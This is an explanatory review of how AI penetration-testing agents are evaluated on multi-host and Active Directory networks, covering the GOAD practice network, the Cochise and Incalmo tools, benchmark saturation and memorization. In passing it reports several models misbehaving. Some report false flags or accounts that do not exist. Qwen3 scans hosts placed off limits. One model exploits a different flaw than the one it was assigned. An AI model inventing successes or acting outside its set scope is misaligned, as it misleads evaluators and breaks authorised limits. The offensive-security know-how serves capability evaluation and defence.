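# Evaluating AI penetration testers on multi-host and Active Directory networks

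## Networks, penetration tests and the ways of testing AI on them

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a computer system to find its weaknesses. An organisation hires testers, agrees with them what they may attack, and receives a report of how far they got and by what route. The testers normally start with reconnaissance, finding out what machines exist and what software they run. They then exploit a weakness to get in, try to raise their privileges on the machine they have reached, and go on to lateral movement, which means using access to one computer to gain access to another. Many tests start with the testers already inside the network, which is called an assumed breach, on the reasoning that an employee will eventually open a malicious attachment.

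Penetration tests are expensive, and skilled testers are scarce. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of automated penetration testing, reports that one comprehensive test costs $2,500 to $50,000 and that about 71% of projects have to fit into a single week. Since 2023 researchers have been building tools in which a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, carries out the attack by issuing commands, reading the output and choosing the next step. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) counts two papers on the subject from 2023, 37 from 2025 and 29 from the first half of 2026 alone. The tools' results depend heavily on what their developers test them on, and company networks, where penetration testers usually work, are hard to reproduce in a laboratory.

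### Active Directory and the domain administrator

Most large companies use Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing the accounts, computers and permissions of an organisation's network. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing*, a review by Happe and Cito (2025), cites industry studies in which over 90% of Global Fortune 1000 companies use it as their main way of identifying users and controlling what they may do. When an employee logs in at a desk, the computer checks the password with a domain controller, a server that keeps all the accounts of one administrative unit, the domain. If the password is right, the domain controller issues an electronic ticket, which file servers, databases and printers across the company accept without asking for the password again. Anyone who steals the employee's login can therefore reach the same systems.

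A domain administrator is an account with full control over one domain. By default it has administrator rights on every computer in the domain, including the domain controllers. The holder can reset anybody's password, create new accounts, change the settings that every machine in the domain applies automatically, and copy the password data of all the other accounts. An intruder who obtains one such account therefore usually controls the whole domain, and testers usually treat this as the final goal. The account does not by itself give control of systems that the domain does not manage, such as many Linux servers, network equipment, or a neighbouring domain with its own administrators. The intruder can also lose control if a defender notices and disables the account in time.

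These networks are so alike that testers can reuse what they know. Happe describes much of penetration testing as pattern-matching, in which a tester recognises a common misconfiguration from an earlier job or a training exercise and tries what worked then. That may be one reason why language models were able to do this work so readily. The similarity also complicates evaluation. A model that does well on one Active Directory network might do well on thousands of real ones, or it might be repeating steps from public walkthroughs of the weaknesses that practice networks tend to contain.

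### An attack across three computers

Suppose an attacker wants to control the domain of a company with 300 computers, three of which will turn out to matter. The attacker first gets access to a clerk's workstation, with only the clerk's rights. The attacker searches the machine and finds a credential (a password or stored data that can stand in for one) that a support technician left behind after a repair last month. The technician's account is ordinary except that it has administrator rights on the backup server. The attacker logs in to that server, finds in its memory the credential of a domain administrator who logged in this morning, and uses it to open a session on the domain controller. None of the steps after the first access requires a software flaw. Every account works as its owner set it up, and the weakness is in who can log in where.

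The attacker on the clerk's workstation has to find this route, which looks obvious only when the steps are told in order. Perhaps sixty servers are in reach, and nothing marks the backup server as the right one. The search for credentials turns up a dozen strings, most of them expired, and the technician's password opens only one of the servers.

A test on a single machine removes all of this, because somebody has already chosen the target and the tool can assume that a way in exists. *CTFExplorer* (Rani, Milner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models could choose targets themselves. It ran 40 vulnerable web services side by side on one virtual machine and left six models to work out where to look, with a fixed budget for each service. Gemini 3 Pro did best, with 11 correct answers out of 40. The more cautious models, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, submitted no wrong answers but missed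 more than thirty services each. Newer models would surely score higher. The puzzles were also hard in themselves, so the totals reflect the difficulty of breaking in as well as the difficulty of choosing targets. The services came from unrelated competitions and ran as standalone containers, so the models never needed to use a credential from one service on another.

Much of the work on a real network is carrying gains from one step to the next. According to Peng and colleagues, the tool must keep track of which machines it controls, with what rights, and which credentials it holds, and it must use each gain as the starting point for the next throughout a run (one complete attempt by a tool on a test network).

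Testing on a single machine also hides how an AI attacker handles dead ends. *AEGIS* (Tung, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes two recurring problems with AI attackers. They lose track of what they have already tried and repeat it, and they fail to back out when an attack does not work. On a single machine with one flaw, a tool that cannot back out scores zero and moves on to the next test, but on a network it can spend the entire run on a server that leads nowhere.

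Even modest failure rates compound over a chain of stages. A tool with an 80% chance of passing each of six stages, and no retries, completes about 26% of its attempts (0.8^6). The drop was steeper on PentestEval, a 2025 benchmark that splits a penetration test into six stages. According to He and colleagues, tools averaged 0.41 on the separate stages, while fully autonomous ones completed fewer than 6% of whole tests.

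### Puzzles, single flaws and whole networks

The most common tests of AI attackers are taken from capture-the-flag competitions, in which competitors score by extracting a secret string, the flag, from a deliberately weak program, website or cipher. Researchers like the format because marking is automatic and human results provide a point of comparison. Cybench, a widely used set of 40 professional-level puzzles, grades each one by how long the fastest human team took to solve it. He et al. note that this time varies 747-fold across the set, so an average score reflects the mix of puzzles about as much as the model's ability. They also point out that, unlike in a real penetration test, the target is already known, a flaw certainly exists and nobody is defending.

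The puzzles have also stopped being hard. After exhausting its original set, OpenAI replaced it with 63 challenges, chosen because an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex, rarely solved them even with a lot of computing power. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, scored 96.7% on them. In the September safety document for its next model, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI retired the set as saturated. According to *CT0* (2026), the share of 33 Cybench puzzles that the best systems solved rose from under 20% to above 80% over two years of releases, with a puzzle counted as solved if any of three attempts succeeded. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (2026), Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues at RAND returned to challenges on which people had generally struggled, even with AI assistance. Claude Code, an AI agent that works largely by itself, solved every one in under an hour.

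Some of the high scores may come from memory, since solutions to public puzzles are also public. He and colleagues describe a comparison of the same agent on a fixed set of old puzzles and in live competitions. It exposed 71 cases of agents recalling a flag instead of finding it, and excluding those cases lowered the average success rate by more than a quarter. Whatever the explanation, a set on which the strongest systems all score near the top cannot be used to rank them, and no puzzle set has measured movement through a network.

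Other benchmarks use real flaws instead of invented ones. They choose vulnerabilities from the public CVE catalogue and set up a copy of the affected software for the tool to attack. Results depend heavily on how much the tool is told in advance. In a 2024 test described by He and colleagues, GPT-4 exploited 87% of 15 such flaws when given their catalogue descriptions and 7% without them, so the higher figure mostly measured skill at exploiting a flaw rather than finding one.

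Based on older models, He and colleagues conclude that AI tools still exploit fewer than 15% of real vulnerabilities. OpenAI has since retired CVE-Bench, a collection of 40 known flaws in web applications, together with its puzzles. GPT-6 Astra got full marks on ExploitBench, which contains 41 known flaws in the JavaScript engine V8, but OpenAI suspects that memory inflated this score. In one task, the model could not exploit the assigned flaw, so it recalled a different one from the public record and exploited that instead.

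Peng and colleagues distinguish two further kinds of test between a puzzle and a network. One uses a complete single machine, like those on training sites such as Hack The Box, where the tool starts outside and has to take control. The other isolates one stage of an attack, such as raising privileges on a Linux machine from an ordinary account that the designers provide. They say that success on complete single machines cannot support a claim about lateral movement. Nor can success on one stage support a claim about finishing a whole penetration test, because the designers set the starting point by hand and left out the information that earlier stages would have provided.

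The test that most resembles real penetration testing is a cyber range, a simulated network built for training or testing attackers and defenders. Its designers usually build in a route to the goal, called a planted path, so that they know the goal can be reached. Ranges are scarce in the research literature. Of the 19 benchmark papers that He and colleagues tabulate, eight cover puzzle collections, six cover sets of known vulnerabilities and five are classed as full-scope tests. The largest of those five, CyberGym-E2E, consists of 920 tasks of finding and patching flaws in open-source software, with no network to cross. PACEbench has 32 test environments, and Peng and colleagues report that five of its tasks involve lateral movement. They also single out GOAD, a public Active Directory practice network, and the networks that accompany a tool called Incalmo.

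Much of the gap exists because somebody has to build every machine, keep it working and reset it after each run. Peng and colleagues used puzzles in their own comparison of 15 tools, for which more than 15 researchers spent four months reading over 1,500 logs. They also doubt that the existing ranges can support claims about large company networks in general, because those ranges are small and static.

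He et al. judge that long attack chains in realistic enterprise networks remain largely unsolved. That no longer holds for the newest models, though until very recently models were visibly better at single steps than at whole chains. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security firm that tests models for their developers, reports average success on isolated network-attack tasks of 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 100% for GPT-6 Astra. On the firm's ten long attack tasks, OpenAI reports that Sol solved six at least once and Astra nine. So Sol nearly always succeeded on the isolated tasks but failed four of the long ones on every attempt.

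### What the tool knows and what it may do

Two evaluations on identical machines can measure different things, depending on what the tool knows at the start and what it is allowed to do. A black-box tool must discover the network while attacking it. A white-box tool has the owner's knowledge of the network and access to its machines. In a grey-box test, the tester has partial knowledge, often to imitate an insider with a legitimate login. Black-box testing is the norm for AI tools, so Peng and colleagues limit their survey to it.

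Ground truth is the actual state of the network, including its hosts, software, connections and weaknesses. Evaluators need it even when the tool is not given it, because AI tools report things that are not there. Eight of the 13 open-source tools that Peng and colleagues ran reported a false flag on at least one challenge, and switching to a stronger language model did not fix the problem. Evaluators can spot a false flag on a puzzle immediately, but nobody has a complete list of the weaknesses in a working company network, so an expert has to check every reported finding by hand, and the number of weaknesses the tool missed stays unknown.

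The action set is the actions a tool is allowed to take, which can range from a short fixed list (scan this part of the network, collect the credentials on that machine) to any command at all. With a short list, the model doesn't have to get the details of each command right, so the result mostly reflects how well it plans. He and colleagues attribute much of the efficiency that specialised tools gain over general ones to such restrictions. However, a tool with a fixed list can only find routes made of steps on that list.

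The scaffold is the software around a language model that gives it tools, memory and a way to plan. Every score reflects both the model and the scaffold, and a more elaborate scaffold is not reliably better. In Peng and colleagues' comparison, two general-purpose coding assistants, Kimi CLI and Claude Code, scored 72 and 69 with little more than a simple prompt, beating most of the purpose-built penetration-testing tools. The choice of test can affect the score more than the model or the scaffold does. PentestAgent, a purpose-built tool, solved 21% of a benchmark that many groups share and 74% of a set of 67 targets assembled by its developers, a difference that He and colleagues attribute to the benchmark alone.

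### The criticism from the AEGIS authors

In January 2026 Tung and colleagues, who work at a cyber defence test centre of the Singapore Armed Forces, described shortcomings in existing AI penetration testing tools and their evaluations. They had been looking for tools that could supply realistic attack routes for a large training exercise. They found that most had been tested only on single machines or on flat networks, where nothing separates one machine from another. Evaluations with several hosts either had a narrow scope, for which they gave Active Directory as an example, or limited the tool to a constrained set of actions. The tools were also black-box, so they could not use what a network's owner knows.

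Seven evaluations differ on these points, so each part of the complaint can be checked. Their targets range from a public practice network to a live university network and a hardened government range. Active Directory is narrow as a set of techniques, since a tool could be expert at reusing Windows credentials but unable to attack an outdated web server. It is not narrow in how widely it is used, because 90% of the world's large companies run it, if that figure is right. The charge of narrowness matters to the extent that success on Active Directory doesn't carry over to networks that also include web applications, Linux servers and separate compartments.

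Results are hard to interpret when a tool can only choose actions from a fixed list. The tool may succeed partly because the people who wrote the list included the right steps, or fail because the list lacks a step the model would have thought of itself. Testing the same models on the same network, with the list and with free commands, would show how much the list affects the results.

Part of the complaint about black-box tools is that they waste effort. An exercise designer, or a company testing its own defences, owns the network and has the passwords, so the tool spends time searching for information the owner could supply. A black-box test does suit somebody who wants to know what a criminal could do with the same AI, because the criminal also starts without inside knowledge. But its failures are harder to interpret. When a black-box tool stalls halfway through a network, it may never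 have found the machine that mattered, or it may have found it and been unable to break in. To tell which happened, evaluators need the ground truth about the network, and preferably also a second tool that was given it from the start.

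## Cochise: a black-box tool on an Active Directory training network

Cochise is a program that lets a language model attack a company network by itself, starting from one computer inside it. In *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?*, Happe and Cito (2025) present it as the first fully autonomous AI system to take over accounts on a realistic Active Directory network. The first version of the paper, from February 2025, covered one pair of OpenAI models. A later version compares five set-ups, and the study appeared in a peer-reviewed journal in August 2025.

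Tung and colleagues' complaints about purely Active Directory test networks and black-box tools apply to Cochise. Their complaint about fixed action sets does not, because the model may run any command it generates.

### The training network

The target is Game of Active Directory, or GOAD, a free practice network that the security company Orange Cyberdefense publishes for people learning to attack Windows networks. It has five virtual Windows servers. Three are domain controllers, each for a separate domain, and the other two run web and database software. The accounts are named after *Game of Thrones* characters. Scripts simulate employees by connecting to other machines every few minutes.

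The designers filled GOAD with weaknesses. Some accounts have passwords that appear in standard cracking lists. Others have an insecure setting that lets anyone on the network collect a scrambled form of the password. One domain controller shares a folder with every user, and an administrator's script in that folder contains a working password. An attacker can get in by several routes and combine the weaknesses in different orders.

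Happe and Cito wanted a realistic network because they think simplified benchmarks leave out much of what makes the work hard. For example, Active Directory can lock an account after a few wrong passwords, so an attacker who guesses carelessly loses access to important accounts. A benchmark with lockouts switched off lets a tool keep guessing without penalty. Some attacks on real Windows software also succeed only part of the time, and a failed attempt may crash the target, which blocks every attack path through it. Timing matters too. An attacker who hopes to intercept an employee's login has to be listening when the employee connects, and a network without users has no logins to intercept.

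Four of the five servers also run an up-to-date Microsoft Defender, which automatically detects and quarantines malicious programs. Few test networks of the time had such a defence. Defender probably hindered Cochise less than it would hinder an attacker who plants software on the servers, because Cochise did much of its work from its own Linux machine, which didn't run Defender.

GOAD runs real Windows software in the network of an invented company. The penetration testers who reviewed the runs considered the attacks typical of what works in small and medium-sized firms. Their judgment supports the choice of weaknesses, but it does not establish that a real firm would have so many of them on five servers.

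The realism also takes time and hardware. Installation takes two to three hours, and the machines and the attacker's computer together need at least 48 GB of memory. Each attack damages the network, so it should be rebuilt after every run. Researchers can test a model on thousands of puzzles in the time it takes to do a few dozen runs on GOAD.

### A planner and an executor

Cochise has two components, each driven by a language model. The planner decides what to do next and keeps a task tree, an outline-style to-do list with findings under each item. Happe and Cito took this idea from an earlier tool, PentestGPT. The executor gets one task at a time and carries it out by running commands on a Linux machine inside the network.

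A round begins when the planner updates the tree with the results of the last task. It then picks the most promising task and writes a short brief for the executor, including any passwords or addresses the task needs. The executor proposes a command, reads the output, and proposes another, for up to ten steps. Cochise stops any command that runs longer than ten minutes, which is enough time for a program that listens for logins to capture those of the simulated employees. When the executor finishes or runs out of steps, it writes a summary for the planner, and Cochise erases the executor's memory.

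In one run, for example, OpenAI's o1 was the planner and GPT-4o was the executor. The executor scanned the network and found the three domain controllers and two other servers. It confirmed nine accounts in one domain by checking a list of possible user names, and it obtained the scrambled password of one account in another domain. The first attempt to crack that password failed because the cracking programs could not read the data's format. The planner recorded the failure in the tree and added a task to collect the data again in the right format. The second attempt worked, and the executor confirmed that the password opened the account. The whole sequence took ten planning rounds.

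Erasing the executor's memory keeps costs down, since the model does not have to reread hours of output at every step. But the planner then has to pass on everything the executor needs, and it often failed to do so. The planner would order the executor to crack a particular scrambled password but leave out the password data or replace it with a placeholder. The executor then searched the disk for a copy or stole the data a second time. Lessons about tools were also lost, so after one executor had worked out how to use an awkward program, the next had to work it out again.

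### What the scenario supplied and ruled out

Cochise is a black-box tool, but it had some information about the network in advance. Every prompt began with a description of the scenario, which included the network's address range and the fact that the company had set everything up in 2022, useful for guessing passwords that contain a year. The attacker's machine already had the names and addresses of the servers.

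It also contained a list of possible user names, which replaced the research on employees that an attacker would do on public websites. Happe and Cito took the idea from a walkthrough of an older version of GOAD, whose author had built a similar list from the Internet Movie Database. So some public knowledge of GOAD reached the models through the experimenters, regardless of how much the models themselves remembered.

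The scenario also supplied a well-known list of leaked passwords for offline cracking, in which an attacker who has stolen a scrambled password tests guesses against it on their own machine, where nobody can see or block the attempts. Online guessing means trying passwords against the live login, which risks detection and lockouts. Happe and Cito write in their methods section that they told the models not to use brute force online, but the prompt in their appendix allows online guessing with short lists that the model makes up itself, provided it avoids lockouts, and bars only the leaked list from that use. The models guessed passwords online in most set-ups, and Gemini-2.5-Flash guessed so fast that it temporarily locked accounts.

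Most of the remaining rules were practical. The models had to avoid certain management addresses and programs with a graphical interface, which Cochise cannot operate. Happe and Cito banned large vulnerability scanners after a model installed one in a preliminary test and started a database update that can take six hours. They also gave the models tips on individual tools, such as which of two related programs was more stable and how to recognise a guest login that accepts any password. The tips contain nothing about GOAD's weaknesses, but they help the models avoid some errors that a tool without them would make.

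### Thirty runs with five set-ups

Happe and Cito limited each run to two hours. They repeated each set-up until two runs in a row produced no new account and no new lead. The o1 and GPT-4o pairing needed six runs, more than any other set-up, so they ran all five set-ups six times. They did the o1 runs in January 2025 and the others in May and June.

Three security experts with 7, 13 and 14 years of experience reviewed the logs. They counted an account as compromised only if Cochise had obtained its password or login data that works in place of a password. They also counted near misses, in which a sensible attack failed because of a small error, and leads, which were concrete openings that the planner had written into its tree but never pursued.

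| Set-up | Accounts taken in six runs | Runs with at least one | Near misses per run | Leads left per run | Model cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 with GPT-4o | 11 | 6 | 1.8 | 6.7 | $23.28 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 5 | 5 | 2.2 | 5.5 | $2.70 |
| GPT-4o | 2 | 1 | 1.8 | 3.5 | $2.59 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2 | 2 | 2.3 | 3.0 | $0.20 |
| Qwen3 (32 billion parameters) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | $1.98 |

The top two set-ups compromised 16 of the 20 accounts. Both use reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. No run compromised more than three accounts. The prompt named control of a domain administrator as the ultimate goal, but Happe and Cito claim compromised accounts for these runs, not captured domains. The task trees included several of the more advanced attacks that lead from an ordinary account to a whole domain, but the planner never selected them.

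The totals are too small for fine comparisons, and the runs are less independent than they look. Gemini attacked the same domain controller every time and tended to compromise the same accounts, so its five successes are more like one success repeated. The o1 planner moved between servers and went for easier targets. Happe and Cito think this approach may suit the planning role better.

Qwen3, a smaller model that an organisation can run on its own hardware, failed because it could not work scan results into the task tree. It had knowledge of the attacks and could carry out a scan, but it kept ordering the same one. It also reported taking over accounts that did not exist, and in some runs it abandoned the attack and wrote incident-response policies instead. After it scanned machines that the prompt had placed off limits, Happe and Cito manually monitored every command.

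When the two hours ran out, the reasoning models still had about six openings they had identified but not tried, which suggests that the time limit shaped the results. Their scores therefore measure speed as well as ability. Planning took about 60% of the time in most set-ups. All the models also wasted time by returning to one task for many rounds. OpenAI's models spent long stretches trying to recover an encrypted password from a script while other openings remained untried.

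Happe and Cito checked individual commands only for o1 with GPT-4o, because the work is slow. They found that 35.9% of GPT-4o's commands were invalid. Some lacked a required setting, and the program rejected them at once. Others contained invalid values that the program accepted, such as a placeholder instead of a password hash. These did more harm because the resulting error often looked like a network fault. Of 34 attempts to use one password-cracking program, 94% failed this way.

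A third of Cochise's commands were broken, and it made progress mostly because it could repair them. The executor read the error message, corrected the command and tried again, and it installed missing programs. GPT-4o habitually called one query tool with an option that prints the help page, where it then found the right option. A fixed action set would have prevented many of these errors, but also some of the more interesting behaviour. The models searched files on shared folders for passwords, which ordinary scanners do not do, and they noticed the *Game of Thrones* theme and guessed passwords to match.

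GPT-4o set up a phishing attack with a fake login page and an email from an imaginary IT support team. The attack could not work because GOAD has no mail server and no people to deceive, but the reviewers' rules still allowed it to count as a near miss. The free action set let the models try attacks that could not succeed on this network, so the count of near misses depends on how generously the reviewers treat such attempts.

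Happe and Cito report a cost of $17.56 per compromised account for their most expensive set-up, o1 with GPT-4o, and compare it with the $100 to $300 an hour that penetration-testing firms charge. The $17.56 is an average of six per-run figures. Dividing the total spent on that set-up by the 11 compromised accounts gives about $12.70. For GPT-4o alone, the paper's $2.41 per account comes from the one run that succeeded, and including the five failed runs raises it to about $7.80.

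The prices make the comparison with human testers look stronger than it is. A firm gives its client a list of weaknesses and advice on fixing them, whereas Cochise compromised a few accounts and produced a long log. The quoted costs cover only the use of the models, not the work of the professionals who read the logs or the person who watched the commands in case a model attacked the wrong machine.

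### The replication report and the small reference version

In March 2026, Happe and Cito (2026) released a replication report to accompany the journal paper, also titled *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?*. It explains how to rebuild the experiment and contains no results for newer models. It names the exact version of GOAD used, which matters because GOAD keeps changing, and comes with the attacker's machine, the analysis scripts and the complete logs. Somebody without the hardware can recompute the tables from those logs, which would catch counting errors but would not show whether new runs give the same results. The report does not include a rerun by an independent team.

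GOAD comes with no authoritative list of its accounts and weaknesses, so the reviewers compared what Cochise reported with the configuration file used to build GOAD. If in doubt, they could test a password on the network. These checks are good at catching invented successes like Qwen3's.

Later in the year, *Cochise* (Happe and Cito, 2026) described a slimmed-down version of 630 lines of code, intended as a baseline for other researchers' tools. The core code of the three other tools they examined runs from about 1,800 to 9,100 lines. Happe and Cito ran the small version on GOAD five times each with Google's Gemini-3-Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Each model captured at least one domain in every run and all three domains in three of its five runs.

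| | Gemini-3-Flash | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that captured all three domains | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Accounts per hour (mean ± deviation) | 15.8 ± 8.2 | 37.8 ± 20.1 |
| Model cost per hour | $1.75 | $21.35 |
| Model cost per account | $0.11 | $0.74 |

In 2025 the best set-up took about one account an hour. The rise to 38 overstates the improvement, because whoever controls a domain can copy the login data of all its accounts. Happe and Cito show a run in which Cochise does so in one go. After that point, the number of accounts depends on how many GOAD's designers created, not on how many separate attacks the model carried out. The number of captured domains is the better measure, and the two models tie on it, although Opus cost twelve times as much per hour.

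The software changed along with the models. The new Cochise has a separate store where both components record findings and compromised accounts, which addresses the earlier problem of tasks arriving without the passwords they needed. The published comparison includes no older model running in the new software, so it is unclear how much of the progress came from the store. Most of the progress probably came from the models, because the new scaffold is still very simple and Happe and Cito call the improvement in off-the-shelf models between the two papers especially concerning.

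Cochise's scaffold is simple, but it may still be necessary. In pilot runs on GOAD, a general coding agent with a minimal scaffold managed the initial break-in but never progressed to a multi-stage attack. The researchers treat this as an observation about one agent with one model, and expect agents to need less scaffolding as models improve.

They also conclude that GOAD is nearly too easy to distinguish better models, since a 630-line program with a cheap model can capture everything in most runs. They suggest hardened networks with fewer weaknesses, networks divided into stages, and active defenders.

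### One network and no answer key

GOAD is a single network design, which Happe and Cito describe as flat, with common Windows weaknesses, like the network of a badly maintained small or medium-sized company. The results support the claim that an attacker already inside such a network, with a current model and a few dollars, can often take it over without human help. This is a serious finding because many such companies exist. It does not extend to networks where the attacker must cross from one compartment to another or get in through unfamiliar software, and Cochise failed on a network that Tung and colleagues built differently.

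GOAD also has no complete list of attack routes, so the share that a tool missed is unknown, as it would be on a working company network. GOAD's website has diagrams of its servers and known weaknesses, but volunteers and developers keep adding new ones, and Happe and Cito judged the diagrams unsuitable as a baseline. Two tools that each capture three domains may have used the same single route, or one may have found twenty others. This hardly matters to somebody asking whether an attacker could get in, but a company that wants an automated tool to find all its problems before an attacker does needs to know what share the tool missed.

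*Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation* is one attempt to fill the gap.

*Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (2026) tests a tool called NeuroSploit on GOAD and measures its coverage of a list of 14 technique categories and seven multi-step attack chains. The tool's developers drew up the list themselves, so a high score may partly reflect a list that suits the tool. They claim an advantage over Cochise because it had shown only account compromise. That was true of Cochise's 2025 runs, but the 2026 version captured all three domains in six of its ten runs, and comparing NeuroSploit with those runs would be fairer.

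Horizon3, which sells an automated penetration-testing product called NodeZero, claimed in August 2025 that NodeZero had solved GOAD in 14 minutes. "Solved" most naturally means that NodeZero gained control of GOAD's domains. It cannot mean that NodeZero found every weakness, since nobody has a complete list to check that against.

NodeZero's 14 minutes on GOAD is not directly comparable with the Cochise runs of the same year, which compromised at most three accounts in two hours. Happe and Cito tested what general-purpose models can do with little help, whereas a commercial product can include attack routines that its engineers wrote in advance. A vendor can also practise on a public network as often as it likes before announcing a time. The comparison also depends on starting conditions, such as whether NodeZero received a list of user names, as Cochise did. A buyer can reasonably conclude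 that NodeZero deals quickly with common Active Directory weaknesses, but the claim doesn't show how it would do on a network its engineers had never seen.

### Remembered answers

Testing on a practice network is a problem if the language model has already been exposed to it, and the models have very likely been exposed to GOAD, since public walkthroughs give its names, passwords and routes. Happe and Cito therefore looked for "non-causal attack flows", steps that make sense only if the model already had the answer. The clearest case would be a model logging in with a correct password that it had never found. They found no such case in the logs.

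This check would catch a model that recites a walkthrough, but it would miss one whose memory only guides its choices. Suppose a model has learned from walkthroughs that one of GOAD's three domains is the easiest to enter. It could scan all the servers, as any tester would, and then try that domain first. Each step would follow from the one before, so the log would look like good judgement. Gemini attacked the same domain controller in every run, and the logs can't show whether it did so because of such a memory or because of a sensible reading of the scan results, which showed an outdated protocol on that server.

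Password guesses are ambiguous in the same way. The reviewers highly valued a model's ability to notice the network's theme and propose fitting passwords, as a clever human attacker would. But GOAD's real passwords are themed and public, so if such a guess opened an account, a reader of the log could not tell whether the model had worked out the password or remembered it.

The models' failures are better evidence against memorization. One of GOAD's shared folders contains a message between two characters that mentions the name of a sword, which is also a password. Every model that got far enough found the message, but none tried the name. A model that remembered the walkthroughs well would have tried it, and would not have wasted as much time on the encrypted password as OpenAI's models did. Memory seems to have contributed little to the 2025 results, which were modest in any case.

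Memorization is harder to rule out for the 2026 results. They are much stronger than the earlier ones, and the paper describes no search for remembered answers. More information about attacking GOAD was also public by then, including the full logs of the earlier runs, which Happe and Cito had published with the commands that worked and the passwords that Cochise recovered. A model trained after that could have learned from Cochise's own attacks on GOAD. Publishing the logs was still right, since other researchers need them, but it makes GOAD less useful for testing later models.

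A direct test would be to change GOAD and run the models again. Because the accounts are defined in a configuration file, an experimenter could rename the users and servers, choose new passwords and move the weaknesses to different machines, while keeping the difficulty about the same. A much lower score on the altered network would mean that some of the model's original score came from memory, while an equal score would mean that its knowledge of Active Directory carries over at least to other networks of this kind.

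## Incalmo: 40 networks and a fixed set of attack steps

GOAD is a single network, so a good result there may not carry over to others. In *On the Feasibility of Using LLMs to Execute Multistage Network Attacks*, Singer, Jain and colleagues (2025) tested AI attackers on MHBench, a collection of 40 networks they built to evaluate a tool called Incalmo. In Incalmo, a language model chooses from a short fixed list of attack steps, and conventional software carries them out. One of the researchers works at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and the rest are at Carnegie Mellon University. An early version of the study covered ten networks and six models, and the current version covers all 40 networks.

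Tung and colleagues' complaints about constrained action sets and black-box tools both apply to Incalmo, which has a fixed set of attack steps and usually starts with little more than a range of network addresses. Their complaint about Active Directory does not apply, because MHBench does not include it.

### Forty networks without Active Directory

The networks in MHBench have between 22 and 50 hosts. The attacker's goal is to steal data or gain control of key hosts, both of which Singer and colleagues call critical assets. An algorithm generated 30 of the networks, and the researchers designed the other 10 by hand, using public reports of real attacks, common company layouts and networks from earlier research.

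The most realistic network imitates a 2017 break-in at Equifax, an American credit-reporting company. The intruders got in through a publicly known flaw that Equifax had not yet fixed in Apache Struts, a framework for building websites. On a web server they found a file with logins for 48 databases. The copy in MHBench has two web servers with the same flaw, one of which holds the file of logins, and 48 databases of invented personal records.

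| Hand-built network | Hosts | What the attacker faces |
|---|---|---|
| Equifax-inspired | 50 | Two web servers, one of which holds the logins for 48 databases |
| Colonial Pipeline-inspired | 45 | Three networks, with five machines that control physical equipment as the goal |
| Enterprise A | 30 | Web servers, employees' computers and databases on separate networks |
| Enterprise B | 40 | A similar layout with a fourth network and more exploits on the way |
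| Chain (two versions) | 25 | Each machine holds the login for one other machine |
| Star (two versions) | 25 | One network in which every machine has a weakness of its own |
| Dumbbell (two versions) | 30 | 15 web servers, each with the login for one of 15 databases |

In the harder versions of the chain, star and dumbbell networks, the attacker also has to gain administrator rights on a machine before reading its data.

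None of these networks uses Active Directory. Their weaknesses are typical of Linux servers: the Struts flaw, login files that anyone on the machine can read, errors in a program that grants administrator rights, and a badly configured network service. Peng and colleagues consider GOAD closer to a real Active Directory network than other test beds, and MHBench is not an alternative to it for testing attacks on Active Directory. MHBench also has no domain administrator account that gives access to every machine, so an attacker in the Equifax network has to take the 48 databases one by one.

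The number of hosts makes these attacks look longer than they are. Singer and colleagues count 246 states in the Equifax network, where a state is something the attacker has achieved, such as access to a web server. For the simpler chain network, they list four states per machine: finding its login, getting in, finding the data and copying it out. If each of the 48 Equifax databases also accounts for at least four, then at least 192 of the 246 states come from repeating the same few steps. The route from outside to any one database is short, and a model that has followed it once can write a loop for the rest. The chain network is a better test of depth because the attacker has to compromise its machines one after another.

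Some details also make the networks easier than real ones. Public reports do not make clear whether the file at Equifax contained other logins, so Singer and colleagues put only database logins in theirs. An attacker in their version never has to sort working credentials from expired ones. The early version also has no defenders. The researchers describe the networks as their best effort from public sources, since companies keep their network details secret.

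### How models failed with free commands

Before building Incalmo, the researchers let three language models run any command to attack the first ten networks. Each model worked from a Linux machine with the necessary tools already installed and had five trials per network. The only success was one trial, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet stole one of the 25 files in the simpler chain network. The researchers also entered PentestGPT's suggested commands by hand, with three trials per network, and stole nothing.

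They used an attack graph to find out why. The graph is G = (S, A, S₀, S_g), where S contains the states an attacker can reach, A the actions that lead from one state to another, S₀ the starting states and S_g the goals. The models reached about 1% to 30% of the states, depending on the network. On the Equifax network they reached two of 246 states (0.8%), about as many as an attacker would reach by finding the two web servers and doing nothing more.

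For the Equifax network and the simpler chain, the researchers wrote their own working attack and compared the models' commands with it. Between 28% and 81% of the commands were irrelevant, meaning that the working attack never ran that program on that machine. Another 9% to 32% were relevant but written incorrectly. Only 235 commands were both relevant and correct, and 229 of those only located machines on the network.

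The share of irrelevant commands overstates how badly the models reasoned. Password guesses counted as irrelevant because no password in these networks could be guessed, but an attacker who doesn't know the network has to try some things that turn out to be useless. The badly written commands are more informative. Cochise could often repair a broken command because the program returned an error message. But a vulnerability scan with the wrong settings reports that the server has no known weakness instead of returning an error, so the model moves on.

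### Five tasks and two services

Incalmo takes the writing of commands away from the model. The model can request five tasks:

- scan a network
- move to another host
- gain higher privileges on a host
- search a host for information
- copy data out

The model writes each request as a few lines of Python that name the task and the machines involved. Ordinary programs then choose the commands, run them and report the result.

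Two services supply information. The environment state service records the hosts, software and logins that the attack has uncovered, and updates the record after every task. Cochise's planner often lost track of such details, and its 2026 version added a similar store. When the model queries it, the attack graph service searches this record and lists possible ways to reach a given host. Neither service uses the owner's knowledge of the network, so Incalmo is still a black-box tool.

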